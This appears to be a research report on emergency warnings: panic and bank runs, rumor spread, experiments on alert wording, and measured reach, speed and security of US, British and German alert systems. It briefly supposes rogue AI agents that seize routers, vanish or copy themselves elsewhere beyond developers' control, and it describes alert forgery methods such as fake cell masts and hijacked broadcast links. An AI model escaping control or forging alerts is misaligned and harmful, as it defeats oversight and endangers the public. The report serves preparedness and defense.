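It is hard to say how often fear of panic delays warnings. Writers on elite panic choose striking cases, and officials who hesitate usually have other reasons too, such as doubt about the evidence. Afterwards, they may also find it more comfortable to say they wanted to avoid panic than to admit they were unsure or protecting themselves.

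### Bank runs and panic buying

Quarantelli's review deliberately excluded financial panics, so his hundreds of field studies of disasters such as fires and storms are not evidence that bank runs are rare.

The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained in 1983 how depositors can destroy a sound bank by acting sensibly. Suppose a bank owes 100 customers $1,000 each. Its loans will eventually bring in $105,000, but it could sell them today for only $80,000. The bank can pay everyone if they all wait, but if they all ask for their money today, the first 80 get it and the last 20 get nothing. A customer who expects the others to withdraw their money should therefore do the same, even if she believes the bank is sound.

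Silicon Valley Bank failed in much this way, although it had real losses as well. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of securities. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and were trying to withdraw another $100 billion the morning after, according to the Federal Reserve's review. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March. More than 90% of its deposits were above the federal insurance limit, so a company that left its money there risked being unable to pay its staff. On 12 March the government promised to protect every depositor, but customers who withdrew on 9 March could not have counted on that.

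Panic buying is a milder form of panic. The economists Martin O'Connell, Áureo de Paula and Kate Smith used records of British households' shopping to study the days before the first COVID-19 lockdown, when shelves emptied. They found that demand rose mainly because more households than usual were buying things like pasta and soap. Households bought only slightly more on each trip, although news reports had featured people with very full trolleys.

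A cyberattack can start the same process. In May 2021, criminals attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carried nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of filling stations ran out of fuel. Buying early made sense for any driver who expected a shortage, but it made the shortage worse.

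An AI incident that hit payments or banks would probably look more like these cases than like a fire. In most fires, everyone benefits if people leave early, as long as the exits can take them. But if everyone in a city tries to withdraw cash on the same evening, most of them will fail. An attack that freezes a bank's app doesn't destroy the bank's assets, but a customer who sees an error message can't tell whether the bank has a technical problem or has run out of money.

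Before recommending an action, officials should ask whether everyone can take it at once. A million people can boil water or unplug a device without getting in each other's way, but they can't all withdraw cash, buy fuel or ring the same helpline at the same time.

Telling people to stay calm is unlikely to stop a run, because each person has good reason to worry about what everyone else will do. Officials need to remove that reason, which they could do by announcing that deposits are safe, that shops will accept delayed payment, or that banks will waive late fees, but only if it's true. Officials have more reason to fear the public's reaction here than in a fire, but silence is still risky because customers can warn one another in private messages, as Silicon Valley Bank's customers did.

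### Why rumors spread

The psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman proposed a simple law in *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947). The amount of rumor, R, varies with the importance of the subject, i, multiplied by the ambiguity of the evidence, a:

R ~ i × a

Allport and Postman modeled the spread of rumor as the importance of an event multiplied by the ambiguity of the evidence about it, because they expected no rumor if either was missing. People don't spread rumors about a trivial mystery, or about an important event whose details everyone can check. In an AI incident with an unknown cause, both importance and ambiguity would be high.

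Allport and Postman also ran experiments in which one person described a picture to a second, who described it to a third, and so on. The descriptions became shorter, a few details came to dominate, and people altered what was left to fit their expectations. But the participants couldn't ask questions or look anything up, which people can do in a real emergency. The formula was more an informed guess than a measured relationship, and later psychologists found that people's anxiety also affected how much rumors spread.

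The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani took a more generous view of rumor in *Improvised News* (1966). He argued that people in an unclear situation pool what they know to work out what is happening, and that they rely on this more when official news can't meet their demand for information. Some of the resulting rumors are true, and a neighbor who says that the local cash machines are empty may be the best source available.

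Allport and Postman's account implies that officials should worry most about how messages change as people pass them on, while Shibutani's implies that the main remedy is to supply reliable information quickly. Both accounts support publishing early and often, because that reduces ambiguity and gives people better information.

Researchers can now watch rumors develop online. Marcelo Mendoza, Barbara Poblete and Carlos Castillo compared how Twitter users treated seven true stories and seven false ones after the 2010 earthquake in Chile. Users questioned or denied the false ones far more often, much as Shibutani would have expected.

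After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, Kate Starbird and colleagues studied a false story that a girl had died while running the race. Tweets repeating it outnumbered corrections by more than forty to one. The largest study of this kind, by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral (2018), followed about 126,000 stories on Twitter. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Most of those stories were not about disasters, however, and people can share a story without believing it or acting on it.

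Official corrections can help stop false rumors. Cynthia Andrews and colleagues (2016) examined two false rumors of emergencies, one about a hijacked airliner and the other about police raids in Sydney. Both faded soon after the airline or the police denied them on Twitter. Two cases can't establish how well denials work in general, and these were unusually easy to settle, since the airline knew where its plane was. A developer whose AI agent has disappeared may not be able to say where it is running.

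### AI-made images, voices and videos

AI-made falsehoods have already appeared in emergencies. During the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, people shared AI-made images of the Hollywood sign burning, though the fires never reached it. When Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica that October, fake videos of the storm spread on social media, some with the watermark of OpenAI's video generator, Sora. These images and videos probably misled some people about the damage, but most contained no instructions.

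A fake image can do practical harm even if few people see it. In December 2025, after a small earthquake in northern England, an apparently AI-made picture showed serious damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster. The rail operator stopped trains while staff inspected the bridge. They found no damage, but 32 services ran late. Stopping the trains was the right decision on the information available. Anyone who can make a convincing picture can now cause similar delays, and during a real emergency a fake might divert inspectors from more urgent checks.

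Fake voices can also do harm even when very few people hear them. In the summer of 2025, someone used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers. This did not happen during a disaster, but in an AI incident, a similar call to the official who approves emergency alerts could do more damage than a video with a million views.

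View counts, the usual measure of a fake's reach, are a poor one because they include automated accounts, people who watched for fun and people who recognised the fake. The viral November 2026 video about a 90-day blackout was prominent enough for FEMA to respond, but that doesn't show how many people believed it or stocked up because of it. Finding out would take a survey like the Swedish one, which asked a sample of the audience what they had believed and done.

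## Experiments on what a warning should say

Researchers have tested which parts of a warning matter most by changing one part of a mock alert at a time and asking people how they would respond. Most of these tests build on Mileti and Sorensen's model and concern five things a warning should include: its source, the hazard and its possible effects, the place, the time, and what to do.

### Alerts for a nuclear explosion

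In 2013 a US phone alert could hold only 90 characters, or about fifteen words. The Department of Homeland Security commissioned a study of how best to use them. Bean, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Testing of Imminent Threat Public Messages for Mobile Devices*, reported eight experiments with 2,012 people online and 155 in a lab. In most of them, participants read an alert about radiation drifting towards them from a nuclear explosion in Los Angeles. This scenario is a useful stand-in for an AI incident because few people know what to do about radiation.

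Participants rated on six-point scales how well they understood the alert, whether they believed it, and whether they thought they might be hurt. They also rated how likely they were to look for more information before acting, which is called milling. The researchers then compared how many people in each group scored above the overall median.

In one experiment, 468 people read either a complete alert or one with a single element missing. When the guidance was missing, the share of readers who scored high on knowing how to protect themselves fell from 52 to 17 percent. This was the largest effect in the experiment (β = −0.48, where 0 means no effect). Leaving out the guidance also raised the share strongly inclined to look for more information from 46 to 66 percent. When the alert didn't describe the hazard, fewer people understood the risk or felt that it applied to them.

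Leaving out the source did no measurable harm, but people in an experiment have no reason to doubt that an alert is genuine, whereas the public would have strong reason to doubt it during a mass impersonation of officials.

The order of the contents mattered less. Researchers showed 218 people one of six orders each. The most successful order gave the source first, then the guidance, hazard, place and time. Of those who read it, 60 percent scored high on feeling at risk, compared with 48 percent for the order then in use. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08), and one of the six would have come out on top by chance even if order made no difference. Bean and colleagues also found in focus groups that this order confused people when the message was long, because they had to read many instructions before they learned what had happened.

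Length made a much bigger difference. In the laboratory, people read the standard 90-character alert, an improved one of the same length, a 140-character version or a 1,380-character version. The longest version told people to go deep inside a large building, and to move to a better one only if they could reach it within five minutes. It also told parents not to collect their children, because schools were sheltering them.

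Of the people who read the longest version, 80 percent scored high on understanding and belief, compared with 33 percent for the standard alert (β = 0.42). They were also less likely to be strongly inclined to look for more information (29 percent, compared with 54 percent; β = −0.35). The longest version did not frighten people more. With only about 40 people per version, the percentages are rough, but *Milling and Public Warnings* (Wood, Mileti and colleagues, 2017) also concluded that longer messages make people less inclined to search for confirmation.

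Three more experiments, with a total of 767 people, compared the radiation alert with alerts about a gunman in a shopping mall and a tsunami. The table shows the percentage of readers who scored high on a combined measure of understanding, belief and ability to decide.

| Hazard | 90 characters | 140 characters | 1,380 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation | 28 | 34 | 62 |
| Gunman | 33 | 54 | 59 |
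| Tsunami | 51 | 51 | 74 |

The short radiation alert did worst, and 67 percent of its readers were strongly inclined to look for more information. With the long messages, differences between hazards on this measure were no longer statistically significant. Bean and colleagues inferred that people fill the gaps in a short alert with what they already know, which is reasonable, though the experiments did not test it directly. Consistent with this, an emergency manager in one of their focus groups said they would act at once on an alert about a gunman or a flash flood but would try to verify one about radiation first.

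If an alert said that an AI agent had taken over people's routers, they would probably have even less background knowledge to help them work out what it left out. Today's limit of 360 characters is an improvement, but it falls in a wide range between the lengths that the researchers tested. Officials could give the rest of the advice on the radio or on a website. Almost everyone in the focus groups wanted a link in the alert, although some worried that it might carry a virus.

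### Names, abbreviations and maps

The experiments did not show which source is best for a warning. In a test with 99 people, an alert from California's emergency agency did better than one signed "WEA", but the difference in how well people understood the two alerts disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' sex and ethnicity.

Focus groups in Denver help explain why. Some people trusted the city police because they were familiar. Others doubted that the police knew anything about radiation, and one person said that a long message from them would look like the work of hackers. A town's police chief would face the same doubts when sending an alert about a rogue AI agent. In a longer message, the police could name themselves and an agency with relevant expertise.

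Abbreviations confused people too. One mother thought "US DHS" (the Department of Homeland Security) looked like something printed on packaged meat. Some people read "Denver PD Shelter now" as directions to a shelter run by the police.

Ordinary words can also be unclear. During a flood in Boulder, Colorado, in September 2013, sirens broadcast a message telling people to go to higher ground. When researchers later asked how far above the creek that meant, the answers ranged from 0 to 500 feet.

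Bean and colleagues also tested maps with 202 people. A map that showed both the danger zone and the reader's own position increased the share who felt strongly at risk from 48 to 64 percent, but a map without the reader's position did not help. If an AI incident has no location, officials would need to give people another way to tell whether they are affected, such as the name and software version of the affected device.

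### The Warning Lexicon

Officials often leave out some of the five contents that researchers recommend. *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Olson, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) found that only 8.5 percent of the US phone alerts it studied contained all five. The sample was 6,080 different messages sent between 2012 and April 2022, excluding weather service and missing-person alerts. The 360-character alerts were more often complete than the 90-character ones.

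Jeannette Sutton, a sociologist at the University at Albany, blamed this partly on weak requirements when she testified to Congress in December 2025. An alerting authority has to prove every month that its software works, but Sutton (2025) noted in *Effective Alerts and Warnings* that a message repeating the word "test" three times is enough.

Sutton, Olson and Waugh (2023) created the *Warning Lexicon*, a collection of ready-made wording, to help officials write complete alerts quickly. It covers 48 hazards and their effects, and has 112 statements of protective action. A writer fills in the sender, hazard, place, time, action and where to find more information. FEMA paid for free software that guides writers through these steps.

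*The Complete Message is the Best Message* (Sutton, Olson and colleagues, 2025) compared Lexicon alerts with two kinds of alert in the style officials now use, one complete and one incomplete. The 973 participants, all from New York City, each read about one of five hazards: a blackout, an infectious disease, a police incident, heavy snow or a chemical release. Those who read the Lexicon alert understood it better, believed it more and felt more able to protect themselves. *Tools for Effective Alerts and Warnings Issued as Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Sutton, 2025) reports that a replication with 1,676 people in five other cities also favoured the Lexicon.

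The Lexicon did not improve every outcome. In the New York experiment, the three kinds of alert did equally well at making people feel at risk and helping them decide what to do. They also left people equally inclined to look for more information, so better wording did not reduce milling, whereas the much longer nuclear message had.

It is also hard to tell which feature of the Lexicon alerts helped. One of the three police alerts told people to stay inside and lock their doors, while another told them to avoid a closed street, so people may have been responding to different advice as well as different wording. A poster by Sutton and Cain (2024) suggests that completeness explains some of the benefit, since the complete alert in the current style also made people feel more able to protect themselves than the incomplete one did.

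Sutton, Walpole and colleagues (2026), in *Content Mapping*, examined completeness more closely by removing one type of content at a time from alerts about a wildfire and a chemical release. The effect of each omission depended on the hazard, so the ranking from the nuclear experiments may not hold for an AI incident.

However, officials might not need a new template for every AI incident. An AI incident could cause a blackout or an outbreak of infectious disease, and the New York experiment included both hazards.

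The researchers have also tested the message that ends an alert. Officials may announce that they have "lifted" an order without saying whether the danger has passed. In experiments that Sutton described, people who read a complete final message, which said that the area was safe and that they could return, felt less need to look for more information and found it easier to decide what to do. Officials would find it hard to say honestly that the danger has passed if an AI agent might have left copies of itself elsewhere.

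### A bad alert and a better one

Snair, Miller and Erwin, in *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, give an example of a bad alert from an invented Missouri county where a derailed train is leaking ammonia. The alert announces a "LVL 3 HAZMAT INCIDENT" and tells everyone in the "ERZ" to "initiate SIP protocols immediately". SIP stands for "shelter in place", which means going indoors and staying there.

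A better version might read: "Riverside County Emergency Management: A derailed train is leaking AMMONIA, a gas that can burn your lungs. If you are north of Highway 54 and west of I-49, GO INSIDE NOW. Close doors and windows. Turn off fans and air conditioning. Do not drive away. Next update at 8:45 AM on local radio."

| Change | What it does |
|---|---|
| "RCEMA" becomes the agency's full name | Readers can tell who is warning them |
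| The hazard level becomes "a gas that can burn your lungs" | Readers learn why they should act |
| The codes for zones and sectors go, but the two highways stay | Readers can work out whether they are in danger |
| "SIP protocols" becomes a list of simple actions | Readers can start without looking anything up |
| "Immediately" becomes "NOW", in capitals and beside the action | The urgent part is easy to find |
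| "Monitor EAS and local media" becomes a time and a place | Readers know when they will hear more |

The rewrite fits easily within 360 characters. The experiments give good support for describing the hazard and the actions plainly. The capitals follow an expert panel's advice, and local drivers would know the abbreviation I-49.

### Alerts drafted by AI

Snair and colleagues argued that generative AI could spare officials much of this work, especially when they must produce versions for phones, broadcasters and social media at the same time. Other researchers have begun to check what the models write.

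For *CrisiText*, Gonella, Campedelli and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini write more than 100,000 warnings for 13 kinds of emergency. They gave the model FEMA's instructions for each hazard and expert advice on tone. Two specialists in crisis communication reviewed 1,000 of the warnings, found wrong advice in 5, and made small edits to another 38.

That is impressive for a small model from 2024, and current models would probably do better. But an error rate of one in 200 is too high for messages that go to whole cities, so a person should still check each one. The specialists also judged only the text, so their review can't show how frightened people would respond to it.

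None of the 13 emergencies was a cyberattack or an AI incident. Gonella and colleagues trained other models on these messages, tested them on kinds of emergency left out of the training, and found that supplying written instructions for the new hazard was essential. An official would therefore need to work out the right protective action before asking a model to draft a warning about a rogue agent.

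AI might be most useful for translation. Gonella, Menini and Guerini (2026), in *CrisiLangs*, trained a small model on about 800 warnings in each of five languages: English, Italian, German, Greek and Bulgarian. Its output was closer to the human-approved versions than the untrained model's. However, only one native speaker per language judged the results. Each chose the best of three of the model's drafts, which doesn't show whether that draft was good enough to send.

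### From stated intentions to behavior

Nearly all of these experiments measured what people sitting safely at a screen said they would do. Bean and colleagues checked their scales against behavior by surveying 496 people who had received the phone alert during the Boulder flood. Those who had understood it better, or felt more at risk, began avoiding flooded areas sooner. But the correlations with delay were only about −0.13, so each score accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation. The interviews took place at least nine months after the flood, when few people could have remembered times accurately.

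In the same survey, how frightened people felt was unrelated to how quickly they acted, so officials have little reason to try to speed people up by making a message scarier.

*Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* reports a field experiment conducted during real spells of threatening weather. It compared standard warnings, which described only the weather, with warnings that also described its likely effects. The longer warnings did not change behavior any more than the standard ones did. Perhaps people already knew what a strong wind could do, in which case describing the effects might help more with an unfamiliar danger.

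The best evidence of how people respond to an unfamiliar danger outside a laboratory comes from the false missile alert in Hawaii. According to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*, most survey respondents did not seek shelter immediately but looked for more information, much as readers of the short nuclear alert said they would.

Researchers have only begun to test messages about AI itself. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), 500 people read messages about the risks of asking chatbots for health information. The researchers measured trust in the chatbots and confidence in deciding when to rely on them. People can take their time over those decisions, but an emergency warning would have to get them to act within minutes. Gore (2024) described early work on testing AI-written messages about cyber security, which is somewhat closer to an emergency warning.

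Testing a real AI warning would not be difficult. Researchers could show people alerts about a rogue agent, some that mention AI and some that don't, then give them a device and record who unplugs it.

### Admitting uncertainty

CERC advises officials to say what they don't know, but many officials fear that this will make people trust them less. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments on whether it does, with 5,780 participants in total. Participants saw facts on subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement that the figures were uncertain. One experiment took place on the BBC News website.

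People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and in the source fell only slightly. Most of that loss came when the researchers expressed the uncertainty in words rather than as a numerical range. This finding is hard to apply to an AI incident, because officials can't give a numerical range for unknowns such as who was responsible.

Sounding certain may lead people to lose more trust if conflicting information appears later. Eleonore Batteux and colleagues (2022) showed 328 British adults either a certain or an uncertain version of a government announcement about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked. All of them then read conflicting information, and those who had seen the certain version lost more trust.

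Stating the uncertainty in a warning can also help people decide. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had students play a game in which they chose whether to salt roads against ice, using forecasts and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Players followed the advice more often, and made better decisions, when the forecast included the probability of freezing.

None of these participants faced an immediate danger. The results support admitting uncertainty about a cause, but they don't show that people will evacuate as quickly when officials sound unsure. Mileti and Sorensen's advice to be open about uncertainty while giving firm instructions is still sensible, though these experiments didn't test doing both together.

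### Revealing a failure first

A developer whose system has caused harm can announce it or wait for a journalist to find out. Researchers call announcing it first "stealing thunder", a term from trial lawyers who reveal the weakness in their own case before the other side can. Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) found that people rated a company as more credible when it announced the bad news itself.

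The benefit of early disclosure depends on how people see the company's motives. In the experiment reported in *Weathering the crisis* (2016), early disclosure worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the company was trying to persuade them. The benefit may also depend on culture. Zhou and Shin's *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?* compared six pairs of real crises in Western and non-Western countries and concluded that early disclosure may not always have the same effect. With so few cases, the study could not separate the effect of culture from that of other differences between the crises.

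These studies mostly concern a company's reputation, while a warning has to protect people. They suggest a developer need not fear speaking first, but they don't show that the public would follow its instructions. The stronger reason to speak early is that the developer may be the only one who knows what its system is doing. If it follows the admission with praise for its safety team, people will probably notice that it is trying to persuade them.

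## Measured performance of alert systems: reach, speed, accuracy and security

On 17 November 2026, at about 2:20 p.m. Eastern time, radio and television stations across the United States interrupted their programmes for an 18-second test message in English and Spanish. Early reports mentioned no major technical problems (Langan, 2026, *Nationwide EAS Test Runs Without Apparent Hiccups*). Detailed results will take longer because stations have until 4 January 2027 to file their data (EconoTimes, 2026, *FCC System Records Nov. 17 EAS Test as Conducted*).

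Federal law requires FEMA to run a nationwide test at least once every three years. This test left out phones, so many Americans who rely on phones and streaming got no message (Griffiths, *Didn't Get Tuesday's FEMA Emergency Alert Test?*, 2026). Texas scheduled a statewide phone test for April 2026 (City of Fort Worth, *Statewide emergency alert test scheduled for next week*, 2026). The latest national measurements of phone alerts date from 4 October 2023, when FEMA tested phones and broadcasters together.

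### Broadcasters

Radio stations, television stations and cable companies must tell the FCC whether they received a national test and whether they passed it on. They did better in 2023 than in 2021, according to the summary in *FCC Releases October 2023 National EAS Test Report* (2024).

| | August 2021 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Received the test | 89.3% | 96.6% |
| Passed it on | 87.1% | 93.6% |

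The FCC thought the improvement was probably due to a change in how FEMA started the test. In 2021 FEMA sent the alert only over the air, so stations had to pick it up from one another. In 2023 they could also get it from IPAWS over the internet.

The older, worse figures are therefore a better guide to an AI incident that takes down the internet. In those conditions, about one in eight broadcasters failed to pass the message on. The 2026 test also started through IPAWS, so even its full results will not show how well the relay between stations works on its own.

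In 2023, a few broadcasters were still running outdated software, and broadcasters in several US territories did much worse than those in the states, according to TV Tech's *Nationwide EAS Test Numbers Improve*. These figures count broadcasters, not listeners, so a station could pass the test even if nobody was tuned in.

### How many phones get the alert

Phone alerts are harder to measure because a phone that receives a cell broadcast sends nothing back. On the day of the 2023 test, FEMA confirmed in *National Emergency Alert Test Results* (2023) that every participating carrier had received the alert, but finding out how many people had received it required asking them.

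FEMA commissioned RAND, a non-profit research organisation, to survey the public about a test of Wireless Emergency Alerts, according to RAND's *Alerting the Nation* (2024). RAND surveyed more than 80,000 people within hours of the test. About 91 percent of adults with working mobile phones said they had received the alert, according to *Do Wireless Emergency Alerts Really Reach the Public?*, an episode of the podcast The Alerting Authority. An industry survey by the Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2023) put the share of adults who received or heard the alert by phone at 95 percent.

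In September 2022, the FCC worked with 37 local and state emergency agencies, which ran 38 tests in small areas and placed volunteers inside them. Of the 518 volunteers who were inside the test areas, 91.1 percent said their phones had shown the alert, according to the FCC's *September 2022 WEA Performance Exercise* (2023). The equivalent figure for the 2021 national test was 89.8 percent.

All of these figures are self-reported, and some people may have silenced the alert without registering what it was. But the RAND and FCC studies recruited participants in very different ways and got nearly the same result, so "about nine in ten" is probably close to the truth for a midday test.

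A real alert might reach fewer people than the 2023 test did. FEMA sent the test as a national alert, which users can't switch off, and publicised it for weeks. An ordinary local alert has neither advantage. The test also took place on a weekday afternoon, when most people were awake. FEMA warned that people who turn off their phone's sound or vibration may not notice an alert, which would matter more at night.

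An alert that reached 91 percent of a city's million adult phone users would still miss 90,000 people. Some would hear about it from neighbours or relatives, whom people often contact to check a warning, but those who live alone might not.

### Who misses out

Andrew Parker and Rachel Steratore, who ran the RAND survey, said in The Alerting Authority's *Do Alerts Really Work?* that people in more rural areas were less likely to report getting the alert. Parker thought the mobile network was probably the cause. People over 65 were the least likely of any age group to report getting the alert and also the least likely to have heard of the system, so some may have received the alert without recognising it.

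Verizon customers were less likely to report receiving the alert than customers of the other major carriers, and owners of less common phone brands were less likely to report receiving it than owners of Apple, Samsung or Motorola phones. People with disabilities were also slightly less likely to report receiving it, but accounting for other differences largely removed the gap.

Some people who receive an alert can't use it. In the 2023 test, some people with disabilities found that the message vanished when they silenced it, or that the type was too small to read. Language can also be a barrier. Parker found no strong difference between English speakers and others in whether they received an alert, but in 2023 phone alerts were available only in English and Spanish. That October the FCC adopted rules for ready-made alerts in 13 languages besides English. Ready-made translations work well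 for tornadoes, which are much the same every time, but probably nobody will have translated an alert about a rogue AI agent in advance.

Local sign-up systems miss different people than phone alerts do. Participation in Oregon's voluntary system is far higher in rural counties than around Portland, as Nanguneri (2026) reported in *Oregon emergency alert system more popular in rural areas than metro area*. An official in Oregon might reach more people by using both systems, since phone alerts seem weakest in rural areas.

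Other people miss alerts because they have switched them off. CBS News reported that 29.5 percent of people in Texas had turned off at least one type of phone alert, the highest rate of any state in RAND's survey. States that issued the most Amber Alerts, which concern abducted children, also tended to have the most people opting out. Texas issued a record 54 in 2024. A Texas flood survivor told CBS News that people might have acted differently that night if they had known the alarm was for dangerous weather and not an Amber Alert.

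Steratore stressed that the links between alerts and opt-outs are only correlations, so they don't show that too many alerts drive people to switch them off. People with subsidised phones opted out almost three times as often as others, and adults under 36 did so more often than older people. Parker said Apple users also opt out more often, and he pointed to phone design. Apple's alert screen has a button that leads straight to the opt-out settings. Officials can't change the button, but they can avoid sending alerts that don't ask people to do anything.

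Some people have good reasons to opt out of alerts. Before Britain's national tests, domestic abuse charities explained how to switch them off on a hidden phone, because the siren sound could reveal the phone to an abuser.

### Speed and accuracy

Once an alert enters the American system, it travels quickly. In the FCC's 2022 tests, half of the people who received the alert got it within two minutes of its reaching IPAWS, and a quarter got it within one minute. The median time for the message to cross a carrier's network was less than a second.

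Whether people who enter the area late get an alert depends partly on how often their carrier repeats it. In letters to the FCC about the 2021 test, AT&T said it repeats an alert every 60 seconds, while T-Mobile said it had repeated the test six times at five-minute intervals on its newer networks. Verizon said it repeats an alert once, after a minute. This may partly explain Verizon's lower score in RAND's survey, although Parker and Steratore didn't establish a cause. The FCC now proposes that anyone who enters the area before the emergency ends should consistently get the alert.

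Alert systems perform much worse on accuracy than on speed. A mast may broadcast to several towns, but phones with geofencing use their own location to show an alert only inside the target area. The FCC tested this by asking two counties in Washington State to place volunteers between 0.3 and 1.1 miles outside the target. About two-thirds of the volunteers' phones that supported geofencing showed the alert anyway.

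That comparison included only 56 phones, so the true success rate could be anywhere from 20 to 46 percent. Some of the failures may have been phones with location services switched off. But the FCC counted phones that never received the alert as successes, because it couldn't distinguish them from phones that had received the alert and correctly hidden it.

Older phones can't geofence. In the same exercise, just under half of the phones the FCC could identify had the feature, compared with an industry estimate of 60 percent. Among 4,768 people who received the alert outside the permitted area, half were more than three miles away and a tenth were nearly twelve miles away or more. These people chose to answer the survey, so the distances don't show what share of everyone outside the area received the alert. The target areas were also small, at half a square mile in cities, and an alert for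 a whole county would spill over by a smaller proportion.

After an attack on one town's water system, people in the next town would probably also be told to boil their water. This would do them little harm, but worried residents may call the utility, and repeated mistaken alerts may lead some people to turn alerts off. Naming the utility in the message would help more than mapping the alert area more precisely.

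### British and German tests

Britain held its second nationwide test of emergency phone alerts on 7 September 2025. The government said the alert would go to about 87 million devices, but that figure is the number it hoped to reach and doesn't show how many phones sounded. In the first test, in April 2023, many customers on the Three network received nothing because of a fault that no laboratory had caught.

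On Germany's first national warning day, in September 2020, many authorities sent their test alerts at the same time and overloaded the system that distributes them. Warnings on phone apps arrived about half an hour late, and people in many places heard no siren because their town no longer had one. After the interior ministry called the day a failure, Germany introduced cell broadcast, tested it nationwide in December 2022, and made the warning day a yearly event.

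An AI incident could cause the same overload, because many towns might discover the problem within minutes of one another. The FCC's small local tests could not have revealed that weakness.

### Forged alerts and hijacked stations

An alert that a station collects from IPAWS carries a digital signature, a code that only the real sender could have produced and that the station's equipment can check. The older type of alert, which stations pick up from one another, has no signature. Anyone with the right equipment can generate its coded tones, and a recording of genuine tones may work just as well.

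A radio presenter demonstrated this by accident in October 2014, when he played a recording of the tones from the 2011 national test on a syndicated programme, *The Bobby Bones Show*. Equipment in several states treated the tones as a real alert and passed them on. The company behind the show, iHeartCommunications, paid a $1 million penalty.

Other intruders have acted deliberately. In 2013 hackers broke into the alert equipment of television stations in Montana and elsewhere and broadcast a warning that the dead were rising from their graves. Some of the equipment still had the manufacturer's default password. In the autumn of 2025 hijackers broadcast alert tones and obscene and racist material on radio stations in Texas and Virginia. According to an FCC notice that November, they had apparently broken into poorly secured devices that carry audio from a station's studio to its transmitter,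 and switched them to the hijackers' own stream.

Few listeners would mistake a warning of a zombie attack or a string of obscenities for official advice, but a hijacker with a clone of the governor's voice could be much more convincing, particularly after real alert tones.

In June 2026 the FCC ordered broadcasters to make security improvements aimed at specific ways of hijacking the Emergency Alert System. It proposed, but did not adopt, a larger change that would require equipment to authenticate every alert before transmitting it. The same order ended work on a broader 2022 proposal. That proposal would have required broadcasters to report break-ins to the FCC, and both broadcasters and phone carriers to certify every year that they had a plan for managing security risks.

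Authenticating every alert would stop a forged one from spreading from station to station. It wouldn't protect a station's listeners if hijackers replaced the audio on its way to the transmitter, because that audio never passes through the alert equipment. But if equipment rejected any alert it couldn't verify, a mistake with a certificate could block a genuine warning, so engineers would need to test the verification with the internet disconnected.

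Phone alerts have a similar weakness, since a phone generally accepts alerts from whatever mast it is tuned to. Gyuhong Lee and colleagues (2019), in *This Is Your President Speaking*, built a fake mast from commercially available radio equipment and sent forged presidential alerts to phones in a shielded room. They estimated that four such transmitters could reach most people in a 50,000-seat stadium. The attack is local and requires someone nearby, but a false alarm in a crowded stadium could be dangerous. The abandoned 2022 proposal would also have required carriers to take steps to ensure that phones displayed only valid alerts.

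Attackers can also stop a system from sending alerts. Many American counties and towns pay for CodeRED, a commercial service that calls, texts and emails residents who have signed up. In November 2025 a ransomware group attacked CodeRED and stole names, addresses, phone numbers and passwords. Its owner, Crisis24, permanently shut down the platform and rebuilt the service elsewhere from a March 2025 backup. Many people who had signed up after that backup had to register again.

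IPAWS, which is separate from CodeRED, kept working, but some authorities also used CodeRED's software to send IPAWS alerts and had to find another way to send them. A county can reduce this risk by keeping a second, independent route to IPAWS and practising with it. Anyone who obtained the stolen list would also know whom to call while pretending to be the sheriff.

### When the power or the network fails

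On 28 April 2025, shortly after 12:30 p.m. in Spain, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity. Engineers restored most of the supply by the next morning. Mobile masts switched to batteries and generators, but coverage shrank through the afternoon as many of these backups ran out. People gathered around car radios and bought battery-powered sets, and radio stations with generators became their main source of news.

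Investigators traced the blackout to an uncontrolled rise in voltage across the grid, not to a cyberattack. A cyberattack would have caused much the same problems for households. In Galicia, three members of one family died of carbon monoxide poisoning, apparently from a generator they were running indoors. Warnings should include advice to keep generators outside, but phones may no longer work by the time people need it.

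Unlike a blackout, a telecoms failure leaves the power on. On 8 July 2022, during an upgrade, the Canadian carrier Rogers mistakenly removed a filter that limited the flow of routing information in its network. The excess data overwhelmed its central equipment, and more than 12 million customers lost service for most of a day or longer. Debit payments failed across the country because the payment network depended on Rogers. Rogers engineers struggled to coordinate the repair because many of their phones used the same network.

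Many Rogers customers couldn't call 911 either, even in places where a competitor's network was working. The masts were still switched on, so phones stayed connected to them and showed a signal, although the network behind the masts was down. Phone alerts couldn't reach those customers for the same reason. People whose phones show a signal may not realise they are cut off from warnings.

| What fails | What people lose | What can still carry a warning |
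|---|---|---|
| Power, for an hour or two | Home television and internet | Charged phones near masts with backup power, battery and car radios |
| Power, for most of a day | Many masts and phones as well | Battery and car radios, loudspeaker vans, people knocking on doors |
| One phone carrier | Its customers' calls, data and alerts, and perhaps card payments | Other carriers' phones, radio, television |
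| The internet | Websites, apps and the IPAWS feed to stations | The relay between stations |

Every row includes some form of radio, which is a strong argument for announcing radio frequencies before an incident. This helps only people who own a radio, and many now rely on the one in their car. According to the Congressional Research Service, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would require new vehicles made in the United States to have AM radio, partly as a backup for when phone and internet alerts fail.

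### From delivery to action

A delivery test begins after someone has decided to send the alert, so it leaves out the origination delay, the time officials take to learn of a danger and act on it. FEMA chose the time of the November 2026 test months ahead, and the FCC's two-minute figure is measured from when IPAWS receives a message. Officials sometimes never send an alert. In Kerr County, Texas, they issued none through IPAWS about the deadly flood of July 2025, according to ProPublica.

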